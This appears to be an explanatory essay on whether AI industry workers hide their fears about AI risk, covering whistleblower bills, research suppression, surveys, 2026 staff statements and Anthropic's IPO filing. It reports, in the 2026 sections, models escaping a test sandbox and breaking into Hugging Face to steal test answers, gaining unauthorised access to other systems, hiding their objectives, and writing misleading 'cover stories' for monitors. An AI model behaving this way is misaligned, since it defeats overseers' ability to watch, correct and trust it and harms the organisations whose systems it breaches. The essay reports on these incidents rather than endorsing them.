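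Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the American bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of it. The bill had not become law by mid-July 2026, and a tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only AI legislation enacted by 3 August.

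The bill would stop companies from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against someone who has made a protected report. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support it but identify several weaknesses. An employee would have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a danger, so the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested shares. It also omits researchers at independent organisations who test a company's models without their own contract with it, and who might notice that the company had published only its reassuring results.

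Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who reports a danger to the press. Even if both worked perfectly and employees told the government about every serious hazard, the public might hear nothing new. If employees at California's AI companies have not spoken publicly more often since January 2026, that doesn't show that SB 53 failed or that employees had nothing to report.

### Channels inside the companies

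OpenAI published its policy for internal whistleblowers in October 2024. Reports under that policy go through the legal team, which would also defend the company if the whistleblower sued. The publication Transformer called this a major conflict of interest and found little detail about what protection employees would receive. Late in 2025, Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would do the same.

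The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report concerns, has campaigned for all the leading companies to publish their policies. One company, which AIWI did not name, responded with a legal letter demanding that it stop. AIWI had been asking the company's employees whether they supported better channels.

AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that many of the insiders the group interviewed did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One respondent to an anonymous questionnaire felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many people it heard from, and employees with a grievance were probably more willing to talk to it. The answers still help show how fear can work, because a law against firing whistleblowers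 will not reassure someone who expects subtler retaliation, such as duller projects and fewer invitations to meetings.

These accounts seem to conflict with the interviews in which researchers at frontier companies said their employers encouraged them to discuss explosive AI progress, but both could be accurate. A company may welcome informal debate about superintelligence and still resent a formal complaint that it skipped a safety test, since only the complaint accuses it of wrongdoing.

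Contracts can also restrain people long after they leave. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a book criticizing the company, its parent Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting the book. Transformer reports that she appeared on stage in London months later and silently gestured to another speaker to answer whenever the conversation approached Facebook. The dispute was about a social network, not the dangers of AI, but it shows that companies sometimes enforce such terms.

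### When employers review research

Employers can also change what researchers publish. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Google explained on an internal page that seemingly inoffensive projects were increasingly raising ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

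Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. In one, a senior manager asked for a positive tone in a paper on recommendation systems, but added that the paper need not hide real challenges. A draft had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and produce unfair results. The published version said instead that they could promote accurate information and fairness.

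Comparing drafts this way is unusually informative because the authors and subject stay the same. Authors also revise papers for their own reasons, but they seldom turn a list of harms into a list of benefits. The policy also required papers on sensitive subjects to pass a review that other papers did not need.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company that same month. She had written a paper with Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from internet text. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru demanded an explanation and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her.

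Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before their deadline and had ignored work on making models more efficient and less biased. The paper passed outside peer review and appeared in 2021, which makes it less likely that it fell below normal standards, though Dean could still have been right about what it left out. To judge whether Google applied its standards fairly, an outsider would need to see how the company treated equally incomplete papers favorable to its models.

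The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules and begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The change seems mostly meant to protect trade secrets, as competitors had built successful products on research that Google published freely. But a current employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than competitors' models, and had blocked another on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might have looked like an attack on a rival. The company said it remained committed to publishing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to do so. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security weaknesses.

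In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that, according to its sources, OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that year, had told colleagues that the economic research team was struggling to reconcile rigorous analysis with advocating for the company. Kwon replied in a memo that OpenAI was not only a research institution and should build solutions to difficult problems as well as publish research about them. A spokesperson said the team did rigorous work that helped the public understand both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause.

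All three reports relied heavily on insiders unhappy enough to talk to journalists, and researchers whose papers passed review easily had no reason to do so. The disputes were about biased products, a model's weaknesses and lost jobs, which could give customers or regulators a reason to act immediately. None was about human extinction. A company that talks openly about extinction may therefore still suppress research on less dramatic harms that are easier to prove.

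### Surveys that ask about keeping quiet

In October 2026 the communications firm Movchan Agency published a survey of AI workers. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% fear of losing equity.

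Readers can't tell whether these percentages hold for the whole industry, or for frontier companies, without knowing how many people answered and how Movchan found them. Those details also matter because a communications firm benefits from a striking headline.

Even with an excellent sample, the question would be a poor measure of silence about danger, because it covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. Someone who once let a colleague's inflated sales figure pass would count the same as someone who hid a dangerous test result. Nearly a quarter of respondents also thought their company overstated what its AI could do, so some of the silence may have been about weak products rather than dangerous ones.

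Asking whether something has *ever* happened also produces high percentages for rare events. If every worker has a 1% chance of holding back in any given meeting, then after 170 meetings 82% of them will have done so at least once and 51% more than once, which is close to what Movchan reported. The respondents could therefore have spoken freely in 99 meetings out of 100, though even a rare silence would matter if the meeting was about releasing a dangerous model.

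In Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson describe a survey of American academics that avoided several of these problems. The survey team drew a random sample from an existing panel of scientists and received answers from 280 people at 131 universities, in fields including computer science. They asked whether respondents had taken particular steps out of fear for their work or careers since the second Trump administration began in January 2025.

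Over half of respondents had checked or changed key words in research proposals, and almost half had reframed their topics. 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said publicly, and more than a third had abandoned at least one planned topic. Respondents can remember whether they deleted a word more reliably than they can say whether they felt silenced. The fixed starting date also excludes a single incident from ten years ago.

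The NIH grant holders in Kempner's study had changed their wording about as often as the newer respondents, but were about half as likely to have dropped studies. This may be because they faced a lesser threat. None of them had lost a grant, whereas just over half of the newer respondents said their overall funding had declined. Some of those respondents may have abandoned topics because they could no longer pay for the work, even though the question asked about fear.

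With 280 responses, random error alone could move each percentage by about six points in either direction. The survey has no data from before 2025 for comparison, and scientists who were angry about the new policies may have been more likely to respond. It covered pressure from the government, so its percentages can't be applied to AI companies, but researchers could put the same questions to people who work there.

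In June 2026, AIWI was still recruiting employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta for a survey with questions about what stops them from speaking up. AIWI screens out impostors partly by asking about small details that only an insider would know. It promises not to record IP addresses and makes every question optional, including the one about where a person works. These precautions should attract some people who would never answer a survey from their employer, but they also make it hard to calculate a response rate or to tell whether worried answers came from all six companies or only one.

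Such a survey would be more useful if it asked employees about specific acts, such as whether, in the past six months, they had removed mention of a risk from a paper before anyone asked them to, left a worrying test result out of a report, or declined to give a journalist their opinion about the dangers of AI. It could also ask whether they did so to protect a trade secret. That would help separate employees who refuse to discuss a training method, as their job requires, from those who leave out bad test results and may be hiding the information that regulators most need.

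## What the same people say to different audiences

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped create modern AI, how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. Hinton, who still worked at Google, said it was "not inconceivable" and that he would say no more. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left the company, and he was soon describing the danger to journalists in detail. He said he wanted to talk about it without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly.

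Few comparisons are this clean, since Hinton was discussing the same danger only weeks apart. But his views had changed as well as his job. He said he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, and that he no longer believed this. He was also 75 and had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so he had less to lose than most of his colleagues.

On 30 May Hinton and hundreds of others, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing together reduces the immediate penalty for speaking described in the threshold model. An employer can't easily punish someone for signing what the chief executive has signed, and critics can't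 dismiss a view shared by hundreds of signers as one person's eccentricity. But each signer gives up control over the wording, and this statement contained no probability, date or remedy.

### From July to November 2026

Three years later, many more people spoke out within a few months. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased system, had escaped an isolated test environment. The models had then broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the security test they were taking.

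*Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their chief executive. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they did not want a pause but did want the option of one later.

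Of the 1,171 people on an early version of the list, 76 added personal comments, which show how differently people can read the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google asked for assurances about governance, safety and the public interest, but did not mention survival.

On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes a long post in which Coxon accused both Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, of acting irresponsibly. OpenAI's old non-disparagement terms would have barred a former employee from making this accusation against it. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at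 stake. Anthropic's staff understood the danger well, he wrote, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of his account within about two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

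Later that month Reuters published excerpts from videos that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had recorded with current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who still worked at DeepMind, called his own estimate of at least a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who still worked at OpenAI, said nobody knew whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job or "maybe all dead". The participants insisted that their concern was sincere and not marketing, but their assurances can't settle the common charge that such warnings serve business.

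In November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

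These anonymous sources said more about particular models and were more critical of particular bosses than Hubinger or Nanda, who had given a number under their own names, but they did not sound more frightened. For example, they said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. By the autumn of 2026 an employee could evidently say in public that AI might kill everyone, but still seemed to need anonymity to say that a model at their own company was deceiving its monitors and that management wasn't taking it seriously enough.

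The report is limited as a measure of opinion because Mills gives no figure for "many" and some of the sources worked outside the two companies. Neither company denied, in its quoted reply, that staff were worried. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and pointed to a delay in training a recent model.

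### Old beliefs or new ones?

The burst of statements could mean that people who had worried for years were finally admitting it, each encouraged by those who had spoken before. Or the summer's incidents could have made people more worried.

Much of the worry was old. The journalist Kevin Roose, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, wrote that when he visited Anthropic in 2023, "dread was a dominant theme". Hubinger had been publishing research since 2019 on how AI systems might come to pursue goals their designers did not intend. Amodei said in a 2023 interview that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be 10% to 25%. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) still gave that range as Amodei's estimate in October 2026.

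The quick replies to Coxon also suggest settled beliefs. Hubinger and Marks are unlikely to have become much more worried in two days, and both wrote about what AI developers believe rather than what had recently changed their minds. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the theory of pluralistic ignorance as his reason for signing the July statement. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

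Yet the July list did not set off a cascade of signatures once it was published. If large numbers of employees had been waiting for others to go first, more than a thousand names, including those of their own chief scientists, should have brought them in. Fortune counted more than 1,200 names on 29 July and more than 1,300 by 9 September, little more than a tenth above the early count of 1,171. The cascade may have happened beforehand, while the organisers were collecting names privately. They may also have stopped advertising the statement once it was out. But the slow growth is some evidence that most people willing to sign this particular text had already done so.

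Other signatories described a change in their views. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had worked on testing AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that the speed of the technology's progress had repeatedly surprised her over the past few years, even as she kept updating her predictions. Her comment is evidence that beliefs were changing, but it suggests that they changed gradually rather than suddenly in the summer of 2026.

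A single incident like the Hugging Face breach could make worried researchers noticeably more worried, but it is a poor explanation for anyone going from unconcerned to Hubinger's estimate. Suppose such an incident was twice as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that was not. A researcher who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should then raise it to about 18%, and one who had put it at 1% should raise it to about 2%. To go from 1% to 10%, a researcher would have to think the breach was 11 times as likely in the dangerous world.

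The timing does not clearly distinguish between the two readings, because an incident can make it easier to speak without changing anyone's mind. Before July, an engineer who talked about models escaping from their test environments risked sounding like a fan of science fiction. Afterwards, the engineer could cite OpenAI's own disclosure.

The evidence fits a combination of the two readings. Safety researchers and Anthropic's leaders, at least, had long believed that AI might kill everyone, but they seem to have changed their minds about how soon it might become dangerous. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might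 be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. He could keep his estimate of 10% to 25% while concluding that there was much less time to reduce the risk.

Fortune noted that Hubinger's 10% was close to machine learning researchers' median estimate in 2022 of the chance of losing control of AI. But the survey question had no deadline, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, so his estimate is more alarming.

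### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Its employees therefore made their July and September statements while the company was preparing to sell shares. The public version of the prospectus appeared on 26 October.

A company can be liable for what it leaves out of a prospectus, unlike an essay or a post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits an important fact, and they do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's managers privately thought their products were dangerous and kept quiet about it to please customers, they had a legal reason to disclose the danger in the prospectus.

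Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), begins "Concerns have been raised", attributes these concerns to people inside and outside the company, and makes the danger conditional on developers failing to use appropriate safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether its management shared the concerns, and the sentence contains no probability.

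Anthropic also devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, while SpaceX, a rival in AI, devoted 38 of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section. This length is weak evidence that Anthropic's managers were frightened, although journalists treated it as remarkable. Axios also counted 50,400 words of risks from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines hardly anyone expects to threaten humanity, and only 15,600 from Meta. Anthropic's list included the loss of key staff, local opposition to data centres and shortages of computing power.

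Companies write long lists of risks because a warning costs little and can protect them in court. If adding a paragraph costs $10,000 in lawyers' time, and omitting it would cost $100 million if the risk materialised, a company should include any risk with a probability above 1 in 10,000. A company could therefore include a paragraph about extinction while thinking extinction very unlikely. Warnings are more valuable when a company first sells shares to the public, because a 1995 American law that protects companies from some lawsuits over mistaken forecasts does not cover those sales. Jay Ritter, who studies such offerings, says sprawling lists of risks are common, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

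Companies also have less legal reason to be frank about extinction than about smaller disasters, because nobody would survive to sue. Anthropic's lawyers had more to fear from an accident that halved the share price and left shareholders to bring a case. Before the filing appeared, a writer for The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. The prediction was largely right, though the company also mentioned the danger to humanity. Ortutay quotes it warning that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business".

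In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic counted the harms AI might do to shareholders and neglected those to everyone else. He found one passing mention in the filing of people relying too much on AI and none of people losing their skills. He runs a register of AI harms that he wants companies to use, so he has an interest in finding gaps. But Chalkidis and Søgaard also found no papers on lost skills in their much larger search of AI research. Investors evidently don't get a fuller account of this harm than readers of conference papers do.

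The specific facts in the prospectus are more informative than its length or its general warnings. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they were. Axios's anonymous sources said something similar a month later, so part of what they described in confidence was already public.

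Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company's filing played down the danger "quite a lot", along with its willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal business with a grand mission. He also reports that it presented AI that improves itself as central to its plans and said it would lose to its rivals without it. In July Amodei had signed a warning that automated AI research could outrun human control. The two positions are compatible, since the warning also said that competition stops any one company from slowing down alone. But investors mainly heard why Anthropic had to automate its research, with less emphasis on the danger that the July statement stressed.

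### One company, several audiences

Anthropic and its staff discussed much the same danger with several other audiences in 2026. After Coxon resigned, the company told the press about its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

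| Statement | Main audience | What it conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's personal estimate | The public | A 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe |
| Hubinger's post | The public and colleagues | A chance above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Policy framework | Lawmakers | The law should require tests for loss of control |
| Reply to Coxon | Newspaper readers | Anthropic tests its models and knows when to slow down |
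| Prospectus | Investors | Some people are concerned about existential risk |

Only the individuals gave numbers, so the differences may depend as much on the speaker as on the audience. They also depend on the subject. City AM reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future superintelligence, so a company spokesperson could defend today's products and still agree with his whole post.

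Amodei is a better comparison, because American law requires a chief executive to sign the company's prospectus. He had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, but he signed a prospectus stating that others had raised concerns. This was reticent, but it hid little because any investor could look up his estimate. Lawyers and banks also help write a prospectus, and they may have objected to a percentage that nobody could defend in court.

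According to Chakravorti, Anthropic warned in the filing that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which gives the company a reason to say less. If an employee writes an essay about extinction, a future plaintiff may use it as evidence. But public statements can also create pressure to say more. Once Hubinger had written publicly that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone, the company could hardly tell investors that nobody there was worried.

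Researchers may be able to test whether the employees' statements changed the prospectus. American rules require a company to make its confidential drafts public before it starts promoting the shares to investors. In late September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to include the warning about existential risk. If the June draft already contained the same sentence, including the reference to concerns within the company, the September posts did not cause it.

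OpenAI would be a useful comparison because it would face the same law, but with a different history and, if Coxon is right, a less worried staff. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI also submitted a draft confidentially. In late October, OpenAI had not yet published a prospectus, and Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expected the offering in 2027. When OpenAI does publish one, its description of losing control of a model will reveal more than the number of pages.

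Lobbying is harder to compare because much of it happens in private. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises critics' accusations that Anthropic opposes whistleblower protections and other rules while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. The June framework, however, asked for a government agency with power to act on test results. Checking the accusations would require comparing the company's letters to legislators with its public statements about the same bills.

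### The people who said nothing

The named employees are good evidence against the idea that AI companies silence everyone who is worried. Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic had no plan for its central safety problem, and in late November Axios still described him as the company's alignment lead. But he, Marks and Nanda all work on AI safety. Worrying about risk is part of the job they were hired to do, so it would hardly surprise their colleagues. The same post might be less welcome from an engineer who builds data centres or sells software to banks. Participants in Palisade's videos said that companies celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution.

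Coxon is a more surprising witness because he had worked on training models. But Fortune does not report what he said in public before he resigned, so his case can't show how much the job had restrained him. His post could equally be the result of a gradual change of mind.

The people who speak publicly can also give a misleading impression of how many colleagues agree with them. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 5,000 employees are seriously worried about extinction. If 10% of the worried employees say so publicly, and 1% of the others say publicly that there is nothing to fear, 100 worried people and 40 unworried ones will speak. About 71% of the speakers will be worried, compared with 20% of the staff. People who aren't worried have little reason to announce it, and a nonprofit that collects testimonials about danger has little reason to look for them.

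Public statements may understate concern if worried employees are more afraid to speak than their colleagues. Someone whose visa depends on their job may share Hubinger's estimate and never post about it. Others may stay silent because they think a letter will achieve nothing, or because they are too busy to read it.

Marks's remark about seniority could be wrong for similar reasons. Senior people are often richer and harder to replace, so they can speak more freely, and a colleague might mistake their frankness for greater concern. AI Impacts found that the most experienced researchers in the field were slightly less worried. But Anthropic's senior staff include founders who started the company because of these dangers, so Marks may well be right about his own workplace. An anonymous poll of Anthropic's employees, broken down by seniority, could test his claim.

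## Choosing mild words to keep influence

Some people who fear that AI systems could take control from humanity deliberately warn officials about a different danger. In 2023 Eli Tyre talked to a number of people working in AI policy while helping to evaluate grants. He guessed that most of them worried more about an AI takeover than about terrorists using AI to design biological weapons, but they talked to officials about the weapons because that concern was easier to defend. Tyre wrote this in a comment on Leahy and Alfour's *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), an essay that condemns the practice.

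These advisers also believed what they said about weapons. An official who listened to them would learn something true about one danger but get the wrong idea of what worried them most.

### Arguments for holding back

Almost everyone Tyre asked about newcomers to AI policy was worried about "poisoning the well". In his example, enthusiastic amateurs propose a licensing system for AI to congressional staff and reveal that they know little about Congress. The staff are polite but laugh about it afterwards. When an experienced group proposes something similar six months later, the staff already associate the idea with fools. Tyre thought this effect was real, but the damage in his example comes from inexperience, so an expert who knows Congress well might be able to mention an AI takeover without causing it. He had also heard, second-hand, of one person in Washington who lost standing after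 admitting to serious concern about a takeover.

Others make modest proposals because they need allies who disagree with them. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built very advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. He would have the world pause AI development if the decision were his, but he promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to stop if its safety measures fall behind its models' abilities. People who thought the danger was distant, manageable or less urgent than staying ahead of other countries could all support such a promise. He also feared that a badly designed pause would lead to a faster race, perhaps because people decided its supporters had raised a false alarm.

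Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader asked how much this explained his support for company policies over an immediate pause. But Karnofsky had published both his estimate of the risk and his wish for a pause. People in politics ordinarily ask for less than they want, and this need not mislead anyone if they say they want more.

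Access to AI companies is also worth keeping. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, makes a case for working with them in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff to adopt cheap safety measures. They know the technology well and judge him harshly if he exaggerates, while campaigners who address the public are under less pressure to get the details right. He can also make most of his more provocative points privately to the people who need to hear them. Someone in his position might sound mild in public simply because the people he wants to persuade work at the companies.

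Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that people who want to seem moderate end up believing moderate things. He cited forecasts associated with Open Philanthropy that put human-level AI at around 2050 and the risk at 5%. If he is right, people who choose mild words as a tactic could eventually lose the private worry they meant to hide. But even if both forecasts were too relaxed, that doesn't show the forecasters were trying to look respectable. Another commenter said the mistakes had not been obvious at the time.

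### The charge of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, kept hearing people worried about AI say that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be best but was impossible. These people would therefore ask for something achievable and avoid extreme statements that might make others stop listening. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, which for them includes hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people, whatever the motive.

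Leahy and Alfour also said the practice made their own work harder. When they called for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed, and pointed to its support for responsible scaling policies. Leahy and Alfour believed that many of those supporters privately wanted a halt too, but their evidence was private conversations that nobody else can check.

They accused Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, of the "loudest silence," but he was a poor example. He replied that he had never hidden his views and often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk. He had also written in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary company policies were no substitute for regulation. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, pointed out that a truck had been circling London's Parliament Square with a video of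 Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. Control AI, a campaign whose director also worked at Conjecture, had rented the truck.

But Leahy and Alfour's complaint was mainly about policy, which the probability on the truck doesn't address. Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic, responded to it directly in the comments. He would gladly press a button that stopped progress towards human-level AI for 50 years, but he did not think a general government pause would be good policy. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying publicly that the danger was real, and that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. On this view, researchers should be frank about the risk but needn't all campaign for the same remedy.

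Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, doubted that the hidden belief was as common as Leahy and Alfour supposed. He gave his own rough estimates, which he said he had not considered carefully.

| Scenario | Greenblatt's chance of doom |
|---|---|
| Overall | 35% |
| A US executive order pauses the scaling of AI models in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulator enforces safety rules passed into law in 2024 | 5% |
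| Countries jointly pause all AI progress, including hardware, for at least ten years | 3% |

Someone with these estimates could sincerely prefer regulation to the kind of pause a president might order. But "I support regulation" sounds calm, and a listener can miss that this speaker thinks there is about a one in three chance of disaster.

Daniel Filan objected to the definition of lying. If he doesn't mention that he takes iron supplements once a week, people will wrongly assume that he doesn't take them, and nobody would call that deceit. Alfour later complained in *On lies and liars* about a reader who thought the courtroom oath to tell "the whole truth" proved that omissions are not lies. Whether an omission is called a lie matters less than what the listener expects to be told. Nobody expects to hear about iron supplements, but an official who asks an expert about the dangers of AI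 probably expects to hear about the one that worries the expert most.

At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters mentioned "various catastrophic projections" and asked what risk human-level AI posed and how soon it might matter. Jason Matheny, who then led the think tank RAND, answered "I don't know" and went on to recommend safety standards, audits and controls on computing power. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this misrepresented what Matheny believed. Arthur Conmy first defended Matheny, reading the question as one about timing, but changed his mind when Ben Pace pointed out that the two previous witnesses had both responded to the suggestion of an apocalypse and played it down. The exchange doesn't record Matheny's private estimate, so "I don't know" could have been sincere. He might have thought the probability too uncertain to state but still high enough to justify the controls.

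### The evidence for bluntness

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI rejected advice to stay within the range of respectable opinion and save up its credibility. It wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and argued that only the full message would produce measures that drastic. It also argued that many people at more diplomatic organisations privately agreed with it but softened the message in public, and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. The strategy gives no data for these claims. MIRI accepted that officials might ignore it or stop inviting it in the short term.

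The last argument depends on how much of the danger modest rules could remove. Greenblatt thought a good regulator would bring the risk down to 5%, so he had much to lose if a blunt message made people stop listening to him. MIRI thought nothing less than a shutdown would work, so it risked little by speaking bluntly.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, offered more evidence in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

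Soares also described how people responded to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said there was no time. Most of the famous people they emailed without an introduction did not reply, and most people working in AI declined to comment.

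Most elected officials also declined to endorse the book. Some praised it privately, but no member of Congress who did so was willing to endorse it publicly. The private praise supports Soares's claim that officials will listen to a blunt warning. But the refusal to endorse the book publicly suggests that they expected repeating such a warning to hurt them, and politicians are in a good position to judge how much it would.

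Shlegeris objected that the dinner showed which worries an official would accept, not how people should express them. He thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and he thought blunt speakers deserved some of the credit for the later change.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that Soares says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill thought it might have passed if it had been slightly milder. Soares thought it had failed to convey the danger. He noted that Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, as though AI were an ordinary industry. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* takes the veto as proof that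 moderation gains nothing, because the frontier companies fought even this bill.

A single veto is consistent with all of these theories, and Soares admits that it did not settle the disagreement. California adopted a narrower law, SB 53, a year later, which supports his friend's view. Soares recalls telling the bill's authors that a blunter version would be less likely to pass but would have a better effect on public debate. They could therefore have agreed about the bill's chances and still disagreed about what to write.

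### Belief, action and trust

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from that of other political changes. Those on AI risk have mostly measured whether people believe a warning or act on it, which is not quite the same as whether they trust the person who gives it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after an event at Harvard where Soares presented the book. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then a moderator questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered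 them.

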